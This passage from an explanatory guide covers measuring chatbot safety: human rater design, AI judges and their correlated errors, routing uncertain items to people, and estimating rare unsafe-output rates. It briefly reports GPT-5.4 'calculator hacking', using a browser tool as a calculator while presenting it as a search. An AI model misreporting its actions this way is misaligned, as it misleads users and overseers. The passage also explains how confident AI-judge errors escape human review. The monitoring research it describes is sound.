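The simulation has to track who gave each rating, because a strict rater is strict on every item. Suppose 40 people each rate the same 125 conversations, giving 5,000 ratings, and their rates of saying "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Differences between raters alone give the average rate a standard error of 2.4 points, which more conversations won't reduce. An analyst who treated the 5,000 ratings as independent would report a standard error of at most 0.7 points.

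On DICES, with 5,000 ratings and a measure based on the raters' most common answer, the p-value was 0.045 when the simulation tracked raters and 0.019 when it didn't. Ignoring raters' habits therefore made the evidence look stronger than it was. The best number of ratings per item also depended on the measure and the dataset:

| What the test measured | DICES, tracking raters | Toxic comments, tracking batches |
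|---|---:|---:|
| Match with the most common answer (accuracy) | 40 | 1 |
| Balance of misses and false alarms (F1) | 40 | 1 |
| Average gap between the spreads of answers | 100 | 20 |
| Another measure of that gap (Jensen-Shannon distance) | 100 | 10 |

These are the best numbers at the smallest budget that passed the test. They are approximate because, above ten, the researchers tried only multiples of 20. The comments came from a dataset in which the same few people rated each batch of 20. One rating per comment was often enough, but this may partly be because the dataset had so few raters, and redrawing from their ratings can't show how other people would have rated the comments. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results resembled those for the comments.

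The altered answers were random, while a real chatbot's faults usually follow a pattern, so a team should run a pilot before using these numbers. Pandita and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 1,000 ratings, with more than ten per item, can capture the spread of opinion. That estimate assumes the ratings of different items are independent, so more ratings may be needed.

With 5,000 ratings, the invented chatbot's team could study disagreement by collecting two ratings on each of 1,500 flagged conversations, then choosing 50 on which the raters split and collecting 40 more ratings on each. The team could then estimate the share of people who object to each disputed reply with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Collecting 40 ratings on each of 125 random conversations would be a poor use of the 5,000, because there is an 88% chance that none of the 125 is unsafe.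 A random sample of 5,000 conversations with one rating each would include about five unsafe ones, but the team couldn't measure disagreement over any of them from a single rating.

The team should spread the last 2,000 ratings over perhaps 200 people, with ten conversations each, so that a few strict raters can't shift all 50 results. If it wants to build per-rater models or juries, it needs fewer people who each rate many more conversations.

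## AI models as raters and as raters' assistants

Collecting 5,000 human ratings takes about 167 hours at two minutes each, and covers at most 0.5% of one day's conversations with the invented chatbot. An AI rater, which is a language model that judges items in place of a person, can read every conversation. Teams use AI raters in three ways:

| Arrangement | What people do | Main danger | Main check |
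|---|---|---|---|
| AI rates alone | Write the policy and label a test set | The AI repeats the same mistake in every label | Compare its labels with people's, by type of item |
| AI rates, people take some items | Label uncertain items and a random sample of the rest | Confident mistakes never reach a person | Test the AI's confident answers separately |
| People rate with AI help | Label every item | People adopt the AI's mistakes | Plant wrong suggestions |

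### Letting a model rate alone

The team gives the model the labelling policy and an item, asks for a verdict or a probability, and stores the answer. Most of the work goes into checking the answers:

1. People label a test set that the team hasn't used to tune the model's instructions. The set needs plenty of unsafe items. With 100 of them, an estimated sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.
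2. The team compares the AI's labels with people's separately for safe and unsafe items, for each language, and for easy and hard cases.
3. The team records the versions of the model, instructions and policy, and repeats the test when any of them changes.
4. People keep labelling a small random sample of new conversations, because users and the chatbot change.

### How closely AI raters match people on safety

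In an early test, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024, *Annotation alignment*) had GPT-4 analyse each DICES conversation and then rate it. GPT-4's yes-or-no verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of 112 people who had called the conversation unsafe. The correlation was 0.51 for the median person's ratings and 0.72 for the average rating of three randomly chosen people.

GPT-4's disagreements with people followed a pattern. It called 27 conversations safe that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given bland advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. It called 21 conversations unsafe that most people called safe, and 15 of these involved either a biased statement, such as a flattering stereotype, or a neutral reply to a hateful remark. Asking GPT-4 again wouldn't remove these differences. Some of its stricter ratings may not be mistakes, since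 the company experts who labelled DICES were also stricter than the public about bias.

Movva and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether White raters or raters of another race had found each conversation more unsafe, and its answers had almost no correlation with the real differences. The groups were small, so the real differences are noisy, but the result gives no support for replacing a varied panel with a model like this.

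GPT-4 is now several generations old, but newer AI raters still do much worse on hard cases than on easy ones. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, built a test in 13 languages from AI regulations and policies. It includes plain requests, requests disguised in professional language, and replies close to the boundary of a rule. The table gives the share of unsafe items that three safety classifiers caught:

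| Classifier | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Borderline replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% | 72% | 44% |
| BabelGuard (7B) | 99% | 97% | 49% |

The researchers trained BabelGuard on requests created the same way as those in the test, which gave it an advantage. They also showed gpt-oss-safeguard and BabelGuard the rule that each item might break, whereas a rater of ordinary traffic has to work out which rule applies. The table behind these figures lists both classifiers' false positive rates on replies as 0.00, but a rate that rounds to 0.00 could be as high as 0.5%, or about 5,000 false alarms a day in the hypothetical traffic.

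The correct answers in this test also came from AI. Five models labelled each item, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. Ten people then rated each item in a sample, and on average they agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time. The sample had only 80 items per language, so the figure for any one language could be off by as much as 8 points.

Agreement can also differ sharply between harmful and harmless items. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, generated harmful requests in many languages and made harmless versions by replacing the dangerous words. AI judges checked both kinds. Safety experts who spoke the languages then endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels they reviewed but only 65% of the "benign" ones. At those rates, overall agreement would be 88% on a test set that is 90% harmful and 68% on one that is 10% harmful. The harmless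 requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be higher.

### Why agreement between AI raters is weak evidence

An AI rater may miss another's mistakes because it makes the same ones. Kohli's nine judges shared many of their mistakes, and so do other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this. More accurate models shared more mistakes, even when different companies had built them. An AI judge usually overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it would have made the same mistake.

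*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of AI judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The study could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, unwritten conventions, and disagreement among the human raters.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of unsafe items, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is:

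p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies this to the invented chatbot's 1,000 unsafe conversations. The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues found within and between families of models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity:

| Pair of AI raters | Missed by each | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
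| Independent errors | 20% and 20% | 0 | 40 |
| Same family | 20% and 20% | 0.36 | 98 |
| Different families | 20% and 20% | 0.26 | 82 |
| Different families, second rater weaker | 20% and 25% | 0.26 | 95 |

Choosing a second rater from another family helps a little, but a small loss of accuracy cancels most of the benefit. The study's measurements look similar. Pairing across families reduced shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims with one way of reading the models, but raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The study tested open-weight models on factual claims, so the rates may differ for safety judgements by the best current models.

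A team can find some shared errors without human labels by asking each model opposite questions. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. Similarly, a team could ask in separate requests whether a reply breaks the medicine clause and whether the reply complies with it. But a model that answers both questions wrongly is still consistent, so this check gives only a minimum count of errors.

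A panel of people gives a better second opinion on an AI model's judgement than another AI model does, because its errors are less correlated with the first model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. The correlation between the errors of two AI models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, was 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between those of a human panel and a model. By the formula used earlier for nine AI judges, the two models counted as 1.25 independent votes, and a panel plus a model counted as 1.42.

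Scoring an AI rater against human majority labels can also hide problems. Suppose the rater matches the majority on 95% of 800 clear replies and 60% of 200 contested ones. Its overall agreement is 88%, but a team that discards the contested replies will report 95%. Keeping them can still mislead, because if people split 60–40 on every contested reply, an AI rater that always sides with the 60% scores 100% and never reflects the other view. For contested replies, the team should ask the AI to predict what share of people would object and compare its prediction with the real share.

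### Sending uncertain items to people

In routing by uncertainty, the AI rates every item and people rate only the items it has low confidence in. The team first needs a measure of confidence, such as how often the AI gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. The team then uses labelled items to find the confidence level below which people are more accurate than the AI, and tests that cut-off on new items.

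Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. Their AI rater searched the web to check 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one. People rated the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less:

| Method | Accuracy on all sentences |
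|---|---:|
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the uncertain sentences (71.3% versus 60.5%). The 10.8-point gain on these sentences, which made up 15% of the total, raises overall accuracy by 1.6 points. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

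Routing sent fewer than half of the AI's mistakes to people. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, of which about 111 were among the 280 that went to people, and it was confident about the other 125 or so. If the invented chatbot's AI rater misses 100 unsafe conversations a day and is confident about 53 of them, people who read only the uncertain queue will never see those 53. Random checks would find few of them, as with the classifier's misses earlier, so the team should also test the AI on known unsafe replies from user reports and red teaming, and count how many it confidently passes.

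Shi and colleagues had less success with routing. On their tasks, panels of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they were often right about different items. A router that always picked the correct answer when either source had it would have reached 78.0%. The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source.

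The main weakness was in the confidence scores. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, Sonnet reported higher confidence in the correct one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Recalibration cannot fix scores that rank wrong answers above right ones. The researchers had also chosen tasks that were hard for models and fitted each routing rule to several kinds of task at once. A team with one well-defined task may do better, but it should compare routing with the AI alone and people alone before adopting routing.

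### Helping people find faults

In the remaining arrangement, a person still rates every item, but an AI model points out possible faults or supplies evidence. OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and recorded them. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT.

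CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors were given its critique to edit, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they found one 6% of the time. This is promising, but the comparison overstates the critic's effect on raters. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and a persuasive but wrong critique may have convinced some people. A fairer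 test would give people the same answers with and without the critique.

How much an AI helps raters depends on which parts of its output they see. Jain and colleagues showed separate groups of raters different parts of their AI fact-checker's output. On uncertain sentences that the AI had judged correctly, search results and quoted evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, with no significant effect where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where it was right, but made raters significantly less accurate where it was wrong. That version did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

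In a later round, when raters had more experience, evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made their ratings worse. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% in the table above, because people from earlier rounds could take part again in the assisted round. Practised raters with no help brought the routed accuracy to 90.3%.

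Shi and colleagues tested two other kinds of help. One showed raters three possible answers with reasons, in random order. The other split the task into smaller questions and filled in those the AI was confident about. The comparison was not a randomised experiment, but both kinds of help had the same drawback:

| | No help | Three possible answers | Smaller questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
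| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | About 36% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Unsafe plans by AI agents recognised | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

Help made people more accurate where the AI was right (by 7.3 points when there were three possible answers) and less accurate where it was wrong (by 16.1 points). If those effects stayed the same, help would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 69% of the time (16.1/(7.3 + 16.1)). An AI rater that is right on 99% of the invented traffic is well above that threshold, yet people using its help would correct fewer of the unsafe replies it missed than they would without help. The team therefore has to measure accuracy separately on items the AI gets wrong.

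Deference is a particular problem on subjective questions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label themes in conversations about subjects such as vaccination. A majority of five raters endorsed 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen when they worked without seeing its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they saw them. People who saw the suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

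The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed labels and false alarms, was 0.47 when measured against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Labels made with a model's help are therefore unsuitable for testing that model.

A cautious procedure for the invented chatbot would be:

1. The rater reads the conversation and records a verdict without help.
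2. The software highlights relevant passages, such as "you were right to stop the tablets", next to the clause they may break. It gives no verdict.
3. The rater can change the answer, and the team stores both versions.
4. The team plants some misleading highlights, and some unsafe replies with no highlights, then compares the results with those of raters who have no help.

Replies without highlights matter because raters may learn to assume that these replies have no problems. Shi and colleagues also suggest, based on earlier research, asking for the rater's own judgement first, but they did not test this.

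### Raters who secretly use AI

Human labels are an independent check on AI only if people produce them. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, though no count is public. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

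People who review the contractors' work look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, and tasks finished very quickly. According to an internal document, they must judge the overall pattern, must not reveal what made them suspicious, and must not use AI detection tools, because these are considered unreliable. Wording, punctuation and speed are uncertain evidence, since some people write formally or work fast. These signs are also little use for yes-or-no ratings, which contain no writing to examine. Keeping the grounds for suspicion secret makes it harder for someone wrongly accused to respond.

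When human raters secretly use AI, they can make an AI rater look more accurate than it is. If honest raters agree with the AI rater 80% of the time, but 20% of the "human" labels are copied from the same model, the measured agreement will be 84%. A contractor who pastes a real conversation into an outside chatbot also passes a user's private words to another company.

The team can check whether raters are copying answers from chatbots by including gold items that popular chatbots get wrong and most people get right. If an honest rater has a 20% chance of missing each of 20 such items, the chance of missing 12 or more is about 1 in 10,000. A rater who misses that many has probably copied the answers or misunderstood a rule, and the team should ask which before dismissing anyone. The team has to replace these items often, since a new model may answer them correctly.

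A ban on AI doesn't guarantee honest ratings either. Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose between replies at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Ordinary gold items can expose both habits, provided the rater can't tell which items are gold.

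## Estimating how often an unsafe output occurs

The invented chatbot's unsafe rate is 0.1% only if the team counts conversations. Suppose conversations average five replies, and each unsafe conversation contains one unsafe reply. Then 1,000 of 5,000,000 replies are unsafe, or 0.02%. If 400,000 people used the chatbot that day and 950 of them received an unsafe reply, the rate is 0.24% of users. The period also matters because a larger share of users will have received at least one unsafe reply over a week than over a day, even if the share of unsafe replies stays the same. Teams should therefore publish the unit and period with the rate.

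### When the sample contains nothing unsafe

If the true rate is p, the chance that n random items include no unsafe ones is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. The limit rises if the sample does contain unsafe items:

| Unsafe items found | 95% upper limit | With 3,000 conversations |
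|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 0.16% |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 0.21% |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 0.26% |

A team that reads 3,000 conversations and finds no unsafe ones can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would be 1,000 unsafe conversations a day in a system that handles a million. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, the team would have to read 30,000 conversations and find no unsafe ones, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each.

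The limit also assumes that raters catch every unsafe conversation. If they catch only 60%, it becomes 3/(0.6 × n), or 0.17% for 3,000 conversations. If the share they catch is unknown, the limit can't be calculated. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check AI agents handling transactions, makes this point about a batch in which the judge reported a rate of 0%. Its judge recognised about a fifth of the kinds of fault, but the paper warns against using that figure to correct a rate per turn of conversation. That correction requires the share of faulty turns that the judge catches.

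### Pinterest's daily measurement

Reviewers who read a random sample waste most of their time on harmless items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this while still producing a valid rate. Pinterest estimates the share of all post views on a given day in which the post broke a particular policy.

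Every post that somebody saw that day gets a weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

The risk score comes from models that Pinterest already uses to enforce its rules. A post's chance of selection on each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The constant gives every post some chance, even if its score is close to zero. A new post with no score gets a typical one, such as the day's median.

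A language model then labels the selected posts, with 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. To undo the uneven selection, the system divides by each post's chance:

estimated rate = sum of (views × label / chance) ÷ sum of (views / chance)

If two posts have the same number of views but one was 50 times as likely to be sampled, that post counts a fiftieth as much as the other.

The invented chatbot's team could use a simpler version of this method. Its classifier flags 10,890 conversations, of which 900 are unsafe, and passes 989,110, of which 100 are unsafe. The team reads 1,500 random conversations from each group. Each flagged conversation it reads stands for 7.3 conversations (10,890/1,500), and each unflagged one stands for 659. On average, the team finds 124 unsafe conversations in the flagged group, which gives an estimate of 900 for that group. It usually finds none in the unflagged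 group, but about one time in seven it finds at least one, which adds 659 or more to the estimate. Over many repetitions, the estimates average 1,000, the true number. Their standard error is about 270, compared with about 580 for 3,000 conversations drawn at random from all traffic.

### Effective sample size

Uneven weights can also make an estimate worse. A common warning sign is the effective sample size, calculated from the number of items, a, that each sampled item stands for:

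effective sample size = (sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

The effective sample size for the 3,000 conversations above is about 1,530. Yet the estimate is more precise than 3,000 random conversations would give. The formula misses this because it depends only on how uneven the weights are, not on how many unsafe items the sample contains. Pinterest therefore tracks both numbers.

Dobi and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with 10,000 labels a day and a true rate of about 0.5%. Including the risk score in the weights made the 95% interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Squaring the score narrowed it by roughly another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the plain score, even though a fifth of the selected posts were violations, because a few posts with tiny chances of selection dominated the result.

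In actual use, Pinterest's samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy, Dobi and colleagues estimate that they can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly rate. They keep the rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

### Why the risk score must not become the label

Counting every high-scoring item as a violation, to save the expense of labelling, would overstate the invented chatbot's rate elevenfold. The figure would also change whenever the team retrained the classifier or moved its threshold. If the team then used the classifier to block replies, the measured rate would fall to zero because no flagged reply would reach a user, but the 100 unsafe conversations that the classifier misses would still occur.

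When the score only guides sampling, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In the Pinterest simulation, making the scores much less informative widened the interval by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. Whenever Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the measurement with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree.

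Reweighting does not correct mistakes in the labels. Before Pinterest starts measuring violations of a policy, it compares the language model's labels with the majority votes of three people. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, selected with the same probabilities as the rest. An ordinary test set could give the wrong error rates if, for example, the model makes more mistakes on widely viewed posts. On one policy, the share of violations caught differed by 18 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so switching models could easily be mistaken for a change in what users see.

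### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

If a team knows its rater's error rates, it can correct the measured rate with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Let θ be the true rate, r the rater's sensitivity and f the false positive rate. The rater flags a share r of the unsafe items and a share f of the safe ones, so the measured rate m is:

m = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

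Collecting the terms with θ gives m = f + (r − f) × θ, and therefore:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

Suppose an AI rater with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% reads a full day of the invented traffic. It flags 900 of the 1,000 unsafe conversations and 999 of the 999,000 safe ones, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate of 0.1%. The formula corrects the measured rate to (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) ≈ 0.1%.

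For rare outputs, the corrected rate depends much more on the false positive rate than on the rater's sensitivity. If the team assumed a sensitivity of 90% when it was actually 80%, the corrected rate would be 11% too low. If the team assumed a false positive rate of 0.1% when it was actually 0.2%, the corrected rate would be more than twice the true rate.

The false positive rate is also very hard to measure accurately. Suppose people check 1,000 safe conversations and find that the AI rater wrongly flagged one. The best estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%:

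| If the false positive rate is really | A measured rate of 0.19% becomes |
|---:|---:|
| 0.003% | 0.21% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.19% | 0% |
| 0.56% | −0.41% |

A negative rate is impossible, so the team can conclude only that the true rate is between zero and 0.21%. Measuring the false positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points would require reading about 96,000 safe conversations, which would take about 3,200 hours.

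People need much less time to check only the conversations the AI rater flagged. The team could read a random 500 of the 1,899 flagged conversations in about 17 hours. If 47% of those are unsafe, then about 900 of all the flagged conversations are, with a margin of error of about 80. Dividing 900 by the rater's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 1,000 unsafe conversations in total, including those the rater missed. This method needs no separate estimate of the false positive rate, but the team still has to know the sensitivity, and the readers have to judge the conversations correctly.

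Another method starts from human labels on a random sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a version called PPI++:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (AI rate in all traffic − AI rate in the sample)

If the AI rater flags a smaller share of conversations in the sample than in traffic as a whole, the sample probably contains too few unsafe ones, so the formula raises the estimate. The analyst chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. With 3,000 human labels and the AI rater above, the best λ is about 0.47, and the standard error falls from about 580 conversations to about 440. The gain is modest, but the method doesn't require separate estimates of the AI rater's sensitivity and false positive rate.

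### Where the correction breaks down

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by r − f, so it becomes unstable when a rater is barely more likely to flag unsafe items than safe ones. With a sensitivity of 30% and a false positive rate of 25%, the formula multiplies any error in the measured rate by 20. A team that reuses old error rates for a new chatbot also assumes that the AI rater judges both chatbots' replies equally well, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out. If the new chatbot's unsafe replies are subtler, the rater's sensitivity will be lower and the corrected rate will be too low.

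A confidence interval should include the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a task in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the 82 papers and the two error rates at random, and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

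This procedure can give false confidence when errors are rare. If people check 1,000 safe conversations and find no false alarms, every redrawn false positive rate will also be zero, although the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. The procedure also assumes that the error rates found on 164 pairs apply to all 65,704 pairs in the study. GPT-5.4's false positive rate of 3 in 94 is about 32 times the invented chatbot's unsafe rate, so a rater with that error rate would be useless for measuring the chatbot's rate.

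Pinterest usually reports the uncorrected rate. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For rare violations, labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up, so the team checks a sudden rise by labelling the same posts again and having experts review the violations that contributed most to it.

### OpenAI's measurements of sensitive conversations

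In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible signs | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

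Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 560,000 people, a figure Futurism reported. The same article says that 2.4 million people confide in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, but 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million. The 2.4 million figure equals the second and third rows added together, which would mix suicidal intent with emotional attachment and count some people twice, since OpenAI says the categories overlap.

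To turn these figures into a rate of unsafe replies, we also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to such messages. If it responded badly to 5% of the messages with suicidal signs, those unsafe replies would make up 0.0025% of all replies. OpenAI reported only how much an update to GPT-5 reduced such failures, and a 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

The company measured the improvement in three ways. It estimated the change in real traffic, had an automated grader score more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, and asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies in total. The other two comparisons used the August version of GPT-5:

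| Reduction in undesired replies | Real traffic | Difficult test set | Clinicians |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The figures for the test sets come from compliance scores, which rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. This choice lowers the old model's score, so part of the rise would probably have appeared with any new model. The improvement may still be large, because the update also targeted these subjects. The clinicians' results are harder to compare because the clinicians used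 a different older model and often disagreed with one another.

OpenAI calls the traffic figures an initial analysis and acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms from its detector, but it gives neither the detector's error rates nor margins of error. This is a serious gap because a detector that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user had shown signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

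A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), gave no new rates but reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. It also described cases where the warning signs are spread over several conversations, which a per-conversation rate could miss.

### Forecasting a rate before release

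OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations with a new model also produces rates, which the company has checked against real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly for 84% of behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real system rather than from changes in what users asked.

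Overall, the forecasts were not significantly better than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as before. They had the smaller error for 11 of the 20 behaviours, and for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The same AI graders labelled the simulated and real conversations, so if they wrongly flagged a behaviour at a constant rate, those errors would appear in both and make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

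Outsiders can replay public conversations instead of private ones. OpenAI found that estimates made this way were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. Even with private data, the company says its method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### The chance that one prompt goes wrong

The rate in traffic is an average over everything users ask:

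rate in traffic = sum over prompts of (share of traffic × chance of an unsafe reply)

A rate of 0.1% could mean that one prompt in 1,000 always gets an unsafe reply, or that every prompt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting one. In the first case, the team can look for the prompts that get unsafe replies and fix how the model responds to them. In the second, anyone who sends the same prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance of receiving at least one unsafe reply.

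Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the chance of a harmful answer for 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around the model's training. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase may come from errors by the AI judge. With 10,000 answers per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would do so at least once for 63% of requests.

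Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling:

1. They made an unsafe version of the model by changing its internal activity as it wrote, pushing it in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones.
2. They sampled answers from the unsafe version, and an AI judge marked the harmful ones.
3. They multiplied each harmful answer by a weight, which is the original model's probability of writing that answer divided by the unsafe version's probability.
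4. They added up the weights and divided by the number of answers sampled.

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it with a probability of 1 in 5. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, which is 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. Pinterest uses the same reweighting for posts.

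The method works only if the unsafe version can write every harmful answer that the original could. If it almost never writes some of them, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. To reduce this risk, the researchers could blend the two models' probabilities, or have the unsafe version begin an answer and the original finish it.

The method's estimates generally matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But the researchers left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so the comparison provides little evidence about chances much below 1 in 10,000. The ordinary estimates are also imprecise. For example, 10 harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as ChatGPT.

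Small changes in a request's wording could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A very low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe on the same subject.

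### Extrapolating to rarer failures

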